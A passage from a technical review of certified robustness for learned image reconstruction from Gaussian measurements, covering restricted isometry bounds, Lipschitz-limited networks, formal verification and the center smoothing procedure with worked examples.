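| 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.027 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.229 | 0.229 |

ADMM-DAD was clearly the more robust network, although its error without an attack rose by more than a third as the training budget grew. At the largest budget, ISTA-net had the same error with and without an attack. A network whose output did not depend on its measurements would also have equal errors, so a small difference between the two does not prove that a method reconstructs well.

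Larger values of N reduced the test errors. The bound grows with N, but it limits only the gap between training and test error, so the test errors themselves can still fall. Kouni's theorem also covers only attacks that take a single gradient step of length ε, and a stronger attack could cause more error than the theorem accounts for. In tests with a ten-step attack, the gap grew at a similar rate.

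### Budgets for a whole population

In distributionally robust training, the adversary has one budget for the whole population of images and measurements. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* proves that the average squared error then stays below

(√R + Lρ)²

where R is the average squared error without a perturbation, L is the Lipschitz constant of the reconstruction method, and ρ is the root-mean-square norm of the perturbations. With R = 1, L = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 4. Making it small requires both an accurate method and a low worst-case gain.

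The training procedure falls between jittering and an attack. It draws several noisy copies of each measurement vector, computes the squared error on each, and combines the errors as T·log(average of exp(error/T)). If four copies have errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5, T = 1 gives 3.7. The result approaches the plain average of 2 as T grows, which is jittering, and the maximum of 5 as T shrinks toward zero, which amounts to an attack by random guessing. A separate search chooses T to suit the budget, retraining the network for each candidate value.

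In a test with signals made of five or ten sine waves, the learned linear inverse kept about as many directions as there were sine waves and nearly eliminated the rest, which contained only noise. The theorem of Raj and colleagues leads to a cap rather than elimination because it assumes that every direction carries signal, so removing any of them reduces accuracy.

On blurred digits and small color photographs, U-Nets trained this way had lower errors at high noise levels than U-Nets trained on data with a single level of Gaussian noise. They also performed better on types of blur absent from the training data. In a test with simpler networks, a tiny budget gave the best results at low noise, while a huge one gave smoother images and performed better at high noise. All the test perturbations were random noise or changes in the blur, with no adversarial search, and none of the experiments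 used Gaussian measurement matrices. The experiments are therefore better evidence of robustness to a changed scanner or a noisier scan than to the worst perturbation.

### Why an average does not certify an image

The theorems in this section all concern averages over images. If the root-mean-square norm of the perturbations over 100 images is limited to 1, an adversary can apply a perturbation of norm 10 to one image and leave the other 99 alone. The training objectives of Raj et al. and Krainovic et al. limit the perturbation of each image separately but still average the resulting errors. If the average worst-case squared error is 4, up to 1% of the images could have a worst-case squared error of 400, and the average does not identify them.

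For deep networks, even the average worst-case loss is uncertain. The exact optima of Raj and colleagues and Krainovic and colleagues apply to linear methods. The loss reported in adversarial training is only a lower bound on the true average worst case, because an attack may miss the worst perturbation.

A linear method can be certified from its matrix, regardless of how it was trained. The capped inverse in the two-by-two example amplifies perturbations by a factor of at most 1.96, so a perturbation of norm up to 0.1 moves the reconstructed image by at most 0.196. The certificate limits only this movement, so the image can still be inaccurate, and here the second pixel is almost entirely missing. The equivalent for a deep network would be a proven limit on its gain around the particular measurement vector, which neither adversarial training nor jittering provides.

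## Guarantees from sparse recovery theory and Lipschitz bounds

Some reconstruction methods are built in a way that limits the error a perturbation can cause in each individual image. The oldest such limit applies to ℓ1 minimization, which returns the image with the smallest ℓ1 norm among all images whose measurements lie within ε of y. It assumes that the image is sparse and that the sensing matrix has the restricted isometry property.

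### The restricted isometry property

A matrix with fewer rows than columns maps some images to zero, but it can still roughly preserve the length of every sparse image. The restricted isometry constant δₖ measures how well it does so. It is the smallest number for which

(1 − δₖ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖z‖²

holds for every z with at most k nonzero coefficients. Two k-sparse images differ in at most 2k coefficients. If δ₂ₖ is 0.2, their measurement vectors are therefore at least √0.8, or 0.89, times as far apart as the images.

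Candes and colleagues proved that if x has at most k nonzero coefficients and δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ < 2, then for every e of norm at most ε the ℓ1 reconstruction x̂ satisfies

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ Cε

The constant C is about 8.8 when δ₄ₖ is 0.2 and about 10.5 when it is 0.25. The theorem restricts only the norm of e, so it covers an adversary who knows the matrix, the image and the algorithm. It bounds the distance from the reconstruction to the true image, so it limits the worst-case error directly. Running the solver requires knowing the budget ε, though, because ε appears in the problem it solves.

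To prove the bound, let h = x̂ − x be the error. The measurements of x̂ and x both lie within ε of y, so ‖Ah‖ is at most 2ε. Since x was also a candidate, the ℓ1 norm of x̂ is no larger than that of x. The ℓ1 norm of h outside the nonzero positions of x is therefore at most its ℓ1 norm at those positions. This concentrates most of h on a few coefficients, and a matrix with the restricted isometry property cannot shrink such a vector by much, so h must be small when Ah is small.

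No method can improve much on this bound except in the constant. Even if an oracle revealed which coefficients of x are nonzero, leaving only their values to be found by least squares, an adversary could still move the estimate by about ε. With δ₄ₖ = 0.2, this estimate's error is at most 1.12ε, about an eighth of the theorem's bound for ℓ1 minimization.

### Where the guarantee runs out

Gaussian matrices with entries of variance 1/m satisfy the condition with overwhelming probability if k is at most a constant times m/log(n/m). The number of measurements therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients, but the constant makes the theorem useless for small images. The singular values of a typical set of 4k columns range from about 1 − √(4k/m) to 1 + √(4k/m), so the theorem's condition requires m to be at least about 74k. With 256 measurements, the theorem can cover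 at most three nonzero coefficients, and probably fewer, because the condition must hold even for the worst set of columns.

The constant of 8.8 is unattainable at this size because it requires every column to have a squared length between 0.8 and 1.2. In a 256 by 784 Gaussian matrix, about 18 columns typically fall outside that range. Using wavelet coefficients instead of pixels doesn't help, because an orthonormal transform leaves the distribution of a Gaussian matrix unchanged.

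Sparse recovery works far beyond these sizes. For example, Genzel and colleagues obtained exact TV recoveries from 100 measurements. The small numbers come more from the method of proof than from the behavior of the algorithm.

Real images are also only approximately sparse. For them, Candes and colleagues proved the bound

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ C₁ε + C₂‖x − xₖ‖₁/√k

where xₖ keeps the k largest coefficients of x and sets the rest to zero. With δ₄ₖ = 0.2, C₁ is about 12.0 and C₂ about 8.8. If the coefficients fall off quickly enough, the second term is of the same order as the error of keeping only the k largest. A long tail of small coefficients can ruin it. Take an image of norm 10 with 10,000 coefficients, and let k be 100. If each of the other 9,900 coefficients is 0.01, they hold just 1% of the image's energy. But their absolute values add up to 99, and the second term comes to about 87. Returning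 a blank image would give an error of 10.

Checking whether a particular matrix has the restricted isometry property is also hard. For k = 2 and 784 pixels, δ₄ₖ depends on about 3 × 10¹⁸ sets of eight columns. *Certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2012) shows that an efficient general test is unlikely. *Computational Complexity of Certifying Restricted Isometry Property* (2014) extends the difficulty to approximate checks, assuming the small-set-expansion hypothesis, a conjecture about graphs. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2017) also shows that approximate checks are hard. A user of a Gaussian matrix can therefore rely on the high probability that a random draw has the property, but usually cannot confirm it for the matrix in hand. By contrast, σ_min of the whole matrix takes a fraction of a second to compute.

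A weaker guarantee needs no such property. Auras and colleagues set out a bound for every method that minimizes ½‖Az − y‖² + R(z) with a convex penalty R. If two measurement vectors are ε apart, their reconstructions z₁ and z₂ satisfy

½‖Az₁ − Az₂‖² + D(z₁, z₂) ≤ ½ε²

where D, the symmetric Bregman distance, compares how R slopes at the two images. For a ridge penalty, D is proportional to the squared distance between the images, so the bound limits the gain. For TV, D can be zero for images that are far apart, such as the signals 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 and 1, 1, 1, 9, 9, which jump at the same place in the same direction. The bound then only limits how far the measurements of the two reconstructions differ.

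Auras and colleagues attacked total variation (TV) reconstruction of 1,024-value signals from 512 Gaussian measurements. In their example, the attack visibly changed the reconstruction but preserved every jump and its direction, as expected when D is small.

### A few measurements corrupted without limit

A broken detector can report any number, which makes an error bound proportional to ‖e‖ useless. A separate model allows at most q of the m measurements to be wrong, by any amount. *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements* (Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly what can still be recovered under this model when nothing is known about the image.

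If two images can explain the same data with q errors each, their measurements differ in at most 2q places. An adversary can therefore hide any part of the image that is no longer measured once some set of 2q rows is deleted from the measurement matrix A. The part that can still be recovered lies in the row space of A no matter which 2q rows are deleted. For example, if a device records the two-pixel measurement [3 4] three times and gets 10, 10 and 500, a majority vote recovers the 10 despite the bad reading. The pseudo-inverse then gives the image (1.2, 1.6), without the null-space part, which was never measured.

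Gaussian rows contain no such repetition. For them, Halder and colleagues proved that the whole image is recoverable in principle if q ≤ (m − n)/2, and that otherwise no linear part of it is recoverable. With 1,000 measurements of 784 pixels, the image is recoverable even if 108 measurements are arbitrarily wrong, but with 256 measurements, a single wrong one means that no linear part can be recovered with certainty.

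If the image is sparse, however, with at most k nonzero coefficients, the same counting argument for a Gaussian matrix allows q ≤ (m − 2k)/2 bad measurements, or 100 out of 256 for k = 28. This shows only that the solution is unique. Finding it may require an exhaustive search, and the argument assumes that the remaining measurements are exact.

### Multiplying the gains

Guarantees for neural networks usually rely on the Lipschitz constant. *Learned reconstruction methods with convergence guarantees* (Mukherjee, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a post-processing method as the pseudo-inverse followed by a network, so the method's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the two constants. If the network has Lipschitz constant L and σ_min is the smallest nonzero singular value of the measurement matrix, a measurement perturbation of norm ε changes the reconstruction by at most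 Lε/σ_min.

With 256 Gaussian measurements of a 784-pixel digit, 1/σ_min is about 1.33. If the network has Lipschitz constant L = 3 and the perturbation budget is 0.5, the certified output radius is 2.0, which is 20% of the norm of a digit with norm 10. If the reconstruction from clean measurements has an error of 1, the error under any perturbation within the budget is at most 3.

Auras and colleagues note that computing the smallest valid L is NP-hard even for a two-layer fully connected network. Multiplying the constants of the layers requires less computation. A linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, and the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call this product an overly pessimistic estimate.

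Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers can greatly overestimate its gain. Suppose one layer multiplies one pixel by 4 and another by 0.25, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 4, so the product is 16, but together they return the image unchanged, which is a gain of 1. For ten such pairs, the product is about 10¹² while the gain is still 1. The product equals the gain only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the one that the next layer stretches most, which rarely happens in a real network. Multiplying the pseudo-inverse's constant by the network's overestimates their combined gain for the same reason.

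Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant when their inputs are unbounded, because they multiply their inputs by weights that depend on those inputs.

### Networks built to have a small gain

Designers can instead fix each layer's Lipschitz constant in advance. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The first is the training penalty used in Parseval networks, which does not guarantee a limit. The second computes each weight matrix from unconstrained numbers, using a formula that keeps the largest singular value at or below 1. The third uses an optimizer restricted to orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all 1. With either of the last two methods, a network of 1-Lipschitz layers is itself 1-Lipschitz at any depth.

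After the pseudo-inverse, though, a Lipschitz constant of 1 is too small, because the network has to restore the differences between images that the pseudo-inverse shrinks. With 256 measurements, a 1-Lipschitz network typically turns two digits that are 5 apart into reconstructions at most about 2.9 apart, so the two errors must add up to at least 2.1. A faithful network needs a gain of 1.75. Multiplying that by the pseudo-inverse's gain of 1.33 gives 2.3, which is roughly the lowest bound on the overall gain that this calculation can certify for an accurate method with 256 measurements.

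Even in plain denoising, where no measurements are missing, Auras and colleagues cite a finding that limiting a network's gain to 1 drastically reduced its quality. Shukla and Nair (2026), in *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration*, narrowed this gap. Each of their 30 layers performs three operations on a running estimate x of the clean image:

1. Mix the estimate with the noisy image y, giving (1 − α)x + αy, where α is a learned number between 0 and 1.
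2. Shrink the fine-scale wavelet coefficients toward zero.
3. Apply a convolution with a largest singular value just below 1/(1 − α), computed exactly by Fourier transform.

The mixing multiplies differences in x by 1 − α, the shrinking never enlarges them, and the convolution brings them back to slightly less than their original size. Each layer therefore has a gain below 1 with respect to x.

On color photographs with mild noise, the network reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 32.7 dB. A 1 dB drop means about 26% more squared error. An earlier denoiser with a proven gain limit reached 30.1 dB, and Restormer, an unconstrained transformer, reached 33.9 dB. When Shukla and Nair scaled every layer of DnCNN, a standard convolutional denoiser, to a gain of 1, it reached only 25.0 dB, hardly better than the noisy images.

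Shukla and Nair state that perturbing their denoiser's input changes its output by no more than the size of the perturbation. Their proof does not establish this, because it holds the noisy image y fixed and varies only x, whereas a perturbation of y enters every layer. With α = 0.5, each layer can add the full size of the perturbation again, so the argument only limits the whole network's gain to about 30. Keeping each convolution's gain at or below 1 would repair the proof, since (1 − α) + α = 1, but it would remove the freedom that convolutions with larger gains provide. In Shukla and Nair's own attacks, the denoiser's output still changed far less than that of DnCNN or Restormer.

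A denoiser whose gain really is below 1 would be useful for compressed sensing in a plug-and-play method. Like an unrolled network, such a method alternates data steps of size λ with a trained clean-up, here a denoiser, but it continues until the image stops changing. If the denoiser has gain L and λ is 1/σ_max², the final image moves by at most

L/((1 − L)σ_max) · ε

With 256 measurements of 784 pixels, σ_max is about 2.75. The limit is then 3.3ε for L = 0.9 and 36ε for L = 0.99, so being barely contractive does not provide much stability. Shukla and Nair tested their plug-and-play method on deblurring and super-resolution, but not on Gaussian measurements. In those tests it often beat versions with stronger unconstrained denoisers, some of which failed to converge.

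### Restoration by a flow

Flow matching restores an image gradually rather than in a single pass through a network. A network learns a velocity field v, and the image z follows dz/dt = v(z, t) from a degraded starting point at t = 0 to a restored image at t = 1. In *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration*, Hotegni, Sonntag and colleagues (2026) derived how much a perturbation can grow along this path.

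Suppose v is ρ-Lipschitz in z, so two images a distance d apart have velocities that differ by at most ρd. The distance between them then grows at a rate of at most ρ times its current value. By t = 1, it has grown by a factor of at most e^ρ, which is about 2.7 for ρ = 1 and 20 for ρ = 3.

Other flows start from pure noise and use the degraded image as an extra input to the velocity field. If the field has a constant of ρ_c with respect to that input, the gain is at most

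(ρ_c/ρ)(e^ρ − 1)

With ρ = 3 and ρ_c = 1, this is 6.4. Both bounds assume that the compared runs use the same random noise and that the equation is solved exactly. Some fields attain the bounds, but a bound can be far too high for others. For example, v = −ρz has the same Lipschitz constant as v = ρz, yet it shrinks every difference by a factor of e^ρ.

A certificate would need a proven value of ρ, which Hotegni and colleagues do not have. They limit the layers' gains approximately. During training, they also search for perturbations that strongly change the velocity, and they penalize any gain above a threshold. They state that these measures give no global Lipschitz guarantee.

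The method was tested on 3,000 degraded photographs of faces. For the flow that starts from the degraded image, it reduced the largest gain the attack found from 1.74 to 1.16 and lowered accuracy by 0.31 dB. For the flow that starts from noise, it reduced the largest gain found from 0.95 to 0.56, but the average gain rose slightly and accuracy dropped by 2.3 dB. The attack estimated the gradient from only 40 queries for images of 786,432 numbers, so the true worst gains could be much higher. With Gaussian measurements, the bound for a flow that started from the pseudo-inverse's image would also include the factor 1/σ_min.

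### Proving a network correct by computer

Formal verification methods analyze the trained network itself to try to prove a property for every input in a given set. The simplest technique, interval bound propagation, passes a range of possible values through the network layer by layer but ignores how the values depend on each other. For example, if two neurons always have the same value between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Tighter methods bound each neuron by linear functions of the input and enclose ReLU between two straight lines wherever its input could have either sign.

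*Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2024) uses such bounds to prove that small networks solve a sparse recovery problem for every allowed signal. The signals have up to 50 entries, of which exactly five are nonzero, each between a known minimum and 1. The networks identify the nonzero positions from the measurements, and solving a linear system then gives the values.

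There are 2.1 million ways to place five nonzero entries among 50. The verifier first bounds the network's output for all of them together. If the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem by the position of the next nonzero entry and bounds each part separately, continuing until it has covered every case or found a counterexample. All the networks passed. The proofs took from seconds to hours, and longer with fewer measurements. Training the sensing matrix along with the network made them faster.

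For a fixed Gaussian matrix that takes 15 measurements of a 30-entry signal, Bunel and colleagues proved their network correct and found a sparse signal on which ℓ1 minimization fails. The comparison favors the network because ℓ1 minimization did not use the fact that every nonzero entry was at least 0.5.

This is a stronger kind of result than a limit on the gain, because it establishes that the answer is right, not just stable. But it assumes exact measurements, so it covers every allowed signal but no perturbation e. Some small perturbations must be harmless, because the network's output has the correct sign with some margin. Dividing the smallest margin by the network's Lipschitz constant would give a safe limit on the size of e, but Bunel and colleagues do not report one. Each new sensing matrix also needs a new network and a new proof. A digit with 100 nonzero pixels has more than 10¹²⁸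 possible patterns, and although one bound can cover many at once, an image is still a much larger problem than 50 entries.

Later work made progress on a weaker property for larger outputs. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) studies networks used to send images by radio. An encoder compresses a CIFAR-10 image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the disturbed numbers that arrive. The decoder's task resembles reconstruction from few measurements, except that a trained encoder replaces the random matrix.

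After ordinary training, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants in the largest decoder was 215.6, and the certified mean absolute error exceeded 1 at every noise level, which is uninformative for pixels between 0 and 1. Training with a penalty on the product lowered the product to 25.5 and the certified error to 0.08.

Describing the disturbance more accurately also tightened the bounds. An error in the receiver's channel estimate rotates all the received numbers by the same unknown angle, but interval methods let each number vary separately and so include many disturbances that cannot occur. When Le and colleagues made the shared rotation part of the network, the median bound fell by up to 41%. For angles up to 10 degrees, they could certify 192 cases instead of 19. In tests with real radios, the largest error was 0.082, below the certified bound of 0.128.

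The same idea would suit a scanner with a known type of fault, such as a common scaling error in all its channels. When e can be any vector within a Euclidean norm bound, there is no such structure to use, and the decoder could be certified only after it was trained for that purpose. Randomized smoothing works with any base model and does not require analyzing its layers, but it needs many evaluations, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

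## Center smoothing: how the certificate is computed

Researchers first used randomized smoothing to protect classifiers. Center smoothing, the method of Kumar and Goldstein, adapts it to models whose outputs are images or other structured objects. Both versions add Gaussian noise w to the input many times, run the base model f on each noisy copy and combine the outputs. For reconstruction, the input is the measurement vector y, and f is the whole method, including the pseudo-inverse. Each entry of w has standard deviation σ. (Without a subscript, σ is not a singular value.)

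### Why voting fails for images

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) combines the outputs by a vote, so the smoothed classifier returns the label that f gives most often. If that label has a probability p above one half, no perturbation of norm below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the result. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, no perturbation of norm below about 0.64 can change the label.

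Voting only works if the same output occurs repeatedly, but two noisy copies of y almost never give exactly the same image, so each reconstruction would get one vote. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem for models that generate text in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*. Counting each distinct answer as its own label makes smoothing "essentially useless", so they use a second model to group answers that mean the same thing.

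Rounding each pixel to black or white would not produce a majority either. In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) study networks that label every pixel, and point out that changing one pixel's label makes the whole output a different class. If each of 784 pixels independently took its usual value in 99.9% of the noisy copies, all of them would do so together in only 46% of the copies.

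Voting on each pixel separately has other drawbacks. Each pixel's certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and these chances add up. At 0.1% per pixel, the chance that at least one of 784 certificates is wrong could be as high as 78%. One unstable pixel can also spoil the result for the whole image. Fischer and colleagues handle this by leaving unstable pixels unlabeled, which is less acceptable in a reconstructed image.

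Because pixels are numbers, the smoothed model could also average the output images pixel by pixel. But Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Detection as Regression* that a few extreme outputs can shift an average. The guarantee for an average therefore depends on the full range of possible outputs. Kumar and Goldstein quote a bound of this kind for averaged images. At ε = 2σ, the bound is 19 for every MNIST digit, while an all-black image and an all-white one are only 28 apart.

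Chiang and colleagues instead use the median to certify the coordinates of an object detector's bounding boxes. At ε = 2σ, a perturbation cannot move the median outside the range from the 2.3rd to the 97.7th percentile of the noisy outputs. If this method is applied to a 784-pixel image, each pixel gets its own range. If every pixel could move by 0.1, the bound on the Euclidean distance would be 2.8, even if no single perturbation could move all the pixels by that much at once. The image made of the pixel medians might also be one that f never produces. Center smoothing avoids both problems by measuring distances between whole images.

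### How much a shift can change a probability

All these certificates rest on one bound. Take any yes-or-no event about the reconstruction, such as "it lies within a distance of 3 from a certain image", and let p be its probability when the noise is added to y. After a perturbation of norm at most ε, its probability is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

For an event with a probability of 95%, this is 74% at ε = σ and 36% at ε = 2σ.

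To see why, we can think of the noisy measurement vectors as a cloud around y, which the perturbation e moves to y + e. The event corresponds to a set of measurement vectors, and the worst set for the guarantee contains a share p of the old cloud and as little as possible of the new one. At a point z, the density of the new cloud divided by that of the old one equals a constant times exp(e·z/σ²), so it depends only on how far z lies in the direction of e. The worst set therefore consists of the points furthest in the opposite direction, with just enough of them to hold the share p, so it is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to e.

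The boundary lies a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) beyond y, and moving the cloud by ε toward it reduces that distance to σΦ⁻¹(p) − ε. Dividing by σ and applying Φ gives the bound. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests. They also show that the bound is the best possible if only p is known about f.

A second proof, in the appendix of *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), shows that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of y, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The noise alone guarantees this bound, whatever the network's weights. The bound covers the pseudo-inverse and the network together, so there is no need to multiply their gains.

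The number of measurements does not appear in the bound, but it affects how hard the base model's task is. With 256 measurements, the noise typically has a norm of 16σ. At ε = 2σ, that is eight times the norm of the largest perturbation the certificate covers. Despite this noise, f must produce similar images from most of the noisy copies.

The guarantee can be improved by using more information about f than a single probability. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) also uses means, variances and gradients. With gradients, it obtains much tighter certificates for a function whose output is a single number, the rotation of a handwritten digit. Center smoothing uses only the basic bound.

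### The procedure

Kumar and Goldstein split the work into two algorithms. The first computes the smoothed reconstruction:

1. Draw 10,000 noisy copies of the measurement vector and reconstruct an image from each.
2. For each of these images, compute the median of its distances to all of them.
3. Choose the image with the smallest median as the output. A ball around it with that median as its radius holds half of the images. (A ball is the set of all images within a given distance of its center.)
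4. Draw 10,000 fresh noisy copies, reconstruct them, and count how many of the new images fall inside the ball. Abstain if the share is below about 46.7%.

The second algorithm computes the certificate:

5. Draw a million more noisy copies, reconstruct them, and measure the distance of each image from the output.
6. Find the radius R̂ that contains a required share of these distances, about 98.5% for ε = 2σ.
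7. Report 3R̂ as the certified output radius ε_out.

Step 4 requires fresh samples because the algorithm chose its ball to fit the first batch. The proof requires the ball to hold at least 45% of all possible noisy reconstructions, which is one half minus a margin Δ = 0.05. The 46.7% limit adds 1.7 points to allow for sampling error with 10,000 samples. Abstentions should be rare because the test does not require a small ball. If the reconstructions are widely scattered, the ball is large but still holds about half of the second batch.

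Comparing 10,000 images with one another takes about 50 million distance computations, and all the images have to stay in memory. For large images, Kumar and Goldstein instead draw about 30 candidate centers and compare only those with the 10,000 images, which takes 300,000 computations. The proof works only if at least one candidate lies in a ball that holds more than half of the probability. The chance that all 30 fall outside it is below one in a billion.

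The full procedure runs the base model 1.02 million times for each certificate. In Kumar and Goldstein's experiments, one example took one to three minutes on a single graphics card. A classical solver that takes one second per image would need almost 12 days.

### Two overlapping balls

The proof is easiest to follow if we ignore sampling error. Let g(y) be the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy reconstructions from y. Let R be a radius large enough that, for every perturbation e within the budget, the ball of radius R around g(y) contains more than half of the noisy reconstructions from y + e.

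Take any such e. The smallest ball for y + e has center g(y + e) and some radius r, and it holds at least half of the noisy reconstructions from y + e. The ball around g(y) holds more than half of the same reconstructions. Together that is more than 100%, so the balls must overlap, and some image z lies in both. By the triangle inequality,

d(g(y), g(y + e)) ≤ d(g(y), z) + d(z, g(y + e)) ≤ R + r

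where d is the distance between two images. The radius r cannot be larger than R, because the ball of radius R around g(y) already holds more than half of these reconstructions and r belongs to the smallest ball that holds half. The output therefore moves by at most 2R.

The factor becomes 3 because the algorithm does not find the smallest ball. Finding it is NP-complete for general distances, so Kumar and Goldstein consider only the sampled images as possible centers. Suppose the smallest ball holding half of the samples has radius r. Any two samples in it are at most 2r apart, so a ball of radius 2r around any one of them also holds half of the samples. The sample with the smallest median distance to the samples therefore needs a radius of at most 2r.

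The radius r in the inequality may therefore double, giving R + 2R = 3R. The other radius does not double, because the second algorithm measures it from the image the first returned. Better approximations of the smallest ball exist for the Euclidean distance and would bring the factor closer to 2.

The margin Δ is needed because of sampling error, which can leave the ball for y + e holding only 45% of its reconstructions. The ball around g(y) must then hold more than 55% of those reconstructions to guarantee that the two balls overlap.

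The proof would still hold if any other image replaced g(y) in the calculation, but a poor center for the reconstructions would make R̂ larger.

### From the budget to a quantile

What remains is to find R̂ without trying every perturbation, and this is where the Gaussian bound comes in. The event is "the reconstruction lies within R̂ of the output". To keep a probability of at least 55% after any shift of norm ε, it must have a probability at y of at least

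p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.55) + ε/σ)

Since Φ⁻¹(0.55) is 0.126, p is Φ(2.126), or about 0.983, at ε = 2σ. A million samples give only an estimate of this probability, so Kumar and Goldstein add a safety allowance:

q = p + √(ln(1/α₂)/(2 · 1,000,000))

Here α₂ = 0.005 is the accepted chance that R̂ comes out too small. The allowance is 0.0016, so q is about 0.985. R̂ is then the distance that 98.5% of the sampled images do not exceed. For other ratios of budget to noise, the same formulas give:

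| ε/σ | Required share p | Quantile q | Samples allowed outside R̂, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.870 | 0.871 | 129,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.948 | 0.950 | 50,400 |
| 2 | 0.983 | 0.985 | 15,100 |
| 2.5 | 0.9957 | 0.9973 | 2,700 |
| 2.8 | 0.9983 | 0.9999 | 90 |
| 3 | 0.9991 | 1.0007 | impossible |

Outliers hardly move the center, but they can weaken the certificate. At ε = 2σ, the base model can produce absurd images from 1.5% of the noisy copies without affecting R̂. If it does so for 2%, R̂ must be large enough to include some of those images. For a fixed budget ε, a lower ratio ε/σ allows more outliers but requires more noise, which spreads the reconstructions further apart. Kumar and Goldstein use ratios of 1, 1.5 and 2.

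In the two-pixel example, the pseudo-inverse has a gain of 0.2. With a budget of 0.5 and σ = 0.25, 98.5% of the noisy images lie within 0.121 of the center. The certified output radius is 0.36, compared with a true worst case of 0.1.

Certification fails once q exceeds 1, because no sample quantile is then high enough. With a million samples, this happens at ε = 2.82σ. Certifying ε = 3σ takes about 3.4 million samples, and ε = 4σ takes almost 8 billion.

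This limit comes from the statistical inequality, not from smoothing itself. The allowance of 0.0016 covers all quantiles at once, and near the top it is far larger than the sampling error. For medians, Chiang and colleagues use the exact binomial probability that a chosen sample lies above the desired percentile. Applying the same calculation to the distances would extend the range to about 4.3σ with a million samples. But R̂ would then be the distance to the farthest of the million reconstructions, and the certificate might be too large to be useful.

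### What the 99% refers to

Kumar and Goldstein state their certificates with 99% confidence, allowing a 0.5% chance of error in each algorithm. The remaining 1% is the most likely it can be that the random noise drawn by the algorithms causes either one to fail. If both succeed, the bound holds for every perturbation within the budget.

The smoothed output for y + e also depends on random noise, and each computation of it has a 0.5% chance of error. The proof therefore covers only an adversary who chooses e before the noise is drawn. An adversary who could predict the noise, for example because the software always starts from the same random seed, might look for a perturbation on which that draw fails. The proof does not rule this out, even though the theorem is worded to cover all perturbations at once.

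Higher confidence in the radius requires only a modest increase in samples, although Brau and colleagues list the extra sampling needed for higher confidence among the drawbacks of smoothing. Cutting α₂ by a factor of a thousand, to 0.000005, with the same allowance takes 2.3 times as many samples. Increasing the ratio of budget to noise requires a much larger increase.

A hospital would not know whether the measurements it received had been perturbed, but it can still use the certificate by running both algorithms on the vector it has. If the clean vector lies within ε of the received one, the smoothed reconstruction from the clean vector lies within ε_out of the one the hospital computed.

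### Which distances are allowed

The proof requires only that the distance d be symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality. It may be zero for two different images. Several measures besides the Euclidean distance therefore qualify, but a certificate does not bound changes that its distance ignores.

The TV distance is the total variation of the difference between two images. It is zero for the signals 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 and 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, because adding the same amount to every pixel does not change the differences between neighbors. A certificate in this distance therefore limits changes to edges and texture but not to overall brightness. Kumar and Goldstein give 1,458 as the largest TV distance between two MNIST digits, but that is the largest total variation of a single image under their formula. The distance between two images can be twice as large, as it is for a checkerboard and its negative,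 which are 2,916 apart.

The angular distance between two images is the angle between them as vectors, divided by π. Doubling an image's brightness doesn't change the distance. The distance can range from 0 to 1, but it is at most 0.5 when neither image has negative pixels.

Perceptual distances compare images by how an image-recognition network responds to them, which tends to match human judgments of similarity better than comparing pixels. One of these, LPIPS, adds up weighted squared differences between the network's activations for the two images. Squared differences violate the triangle inequality: the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. They do satisfy a relaxed version,

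d(a, c) ≤ γ(d(a, b) + d(b, c))

with γ = 2. The proof still works, but it uses the inequality twice. The approximate ball for the perturbed measurements can now have a radius of 2γR̂, and joining the two balls multiplies the sum by γ again. The output therefore moves by at most γ(1 + 2γ)R̂, which is 10R̂ for γ = 2.

Bounding the square root of LPIPS first reduces the factor from 10 to 9. The square root is a weighted Euclidean distance between activations, so it satisfies the ordinary triangle inequality and the factor 3 applies to it. Squaring the result gives 9R̂, with the same center and samples.

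Both the distance and the type of noise can be changed. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) explains that center smoothing works with any type of noise for which a bound like the Gaussian one exists. For example, Laplace noise suits a budget on the sum of the absolute changes. Other schemes remove parts of the input instead of adding noise, and their bounds depend on how many entries the adversary can alter. Combining such a scheme with center smoothing could certify reconstructions even when a few broken detectors output arbitrary values.

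## What smoothing certificates achieve on Gaussian measurements

Kumar and Goldstein tested center smoothing on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. A Gaussian matrix turns each image into 256 measurements, which the adversary perturbs. The base model applies the pseudo-inverse and then a convolutional autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and expands the list back into an image. Kumar and Goldstein chose simple networks that train easily and put little weight on their accuracy, so the experiment tests the certificate more than the reconstructions.

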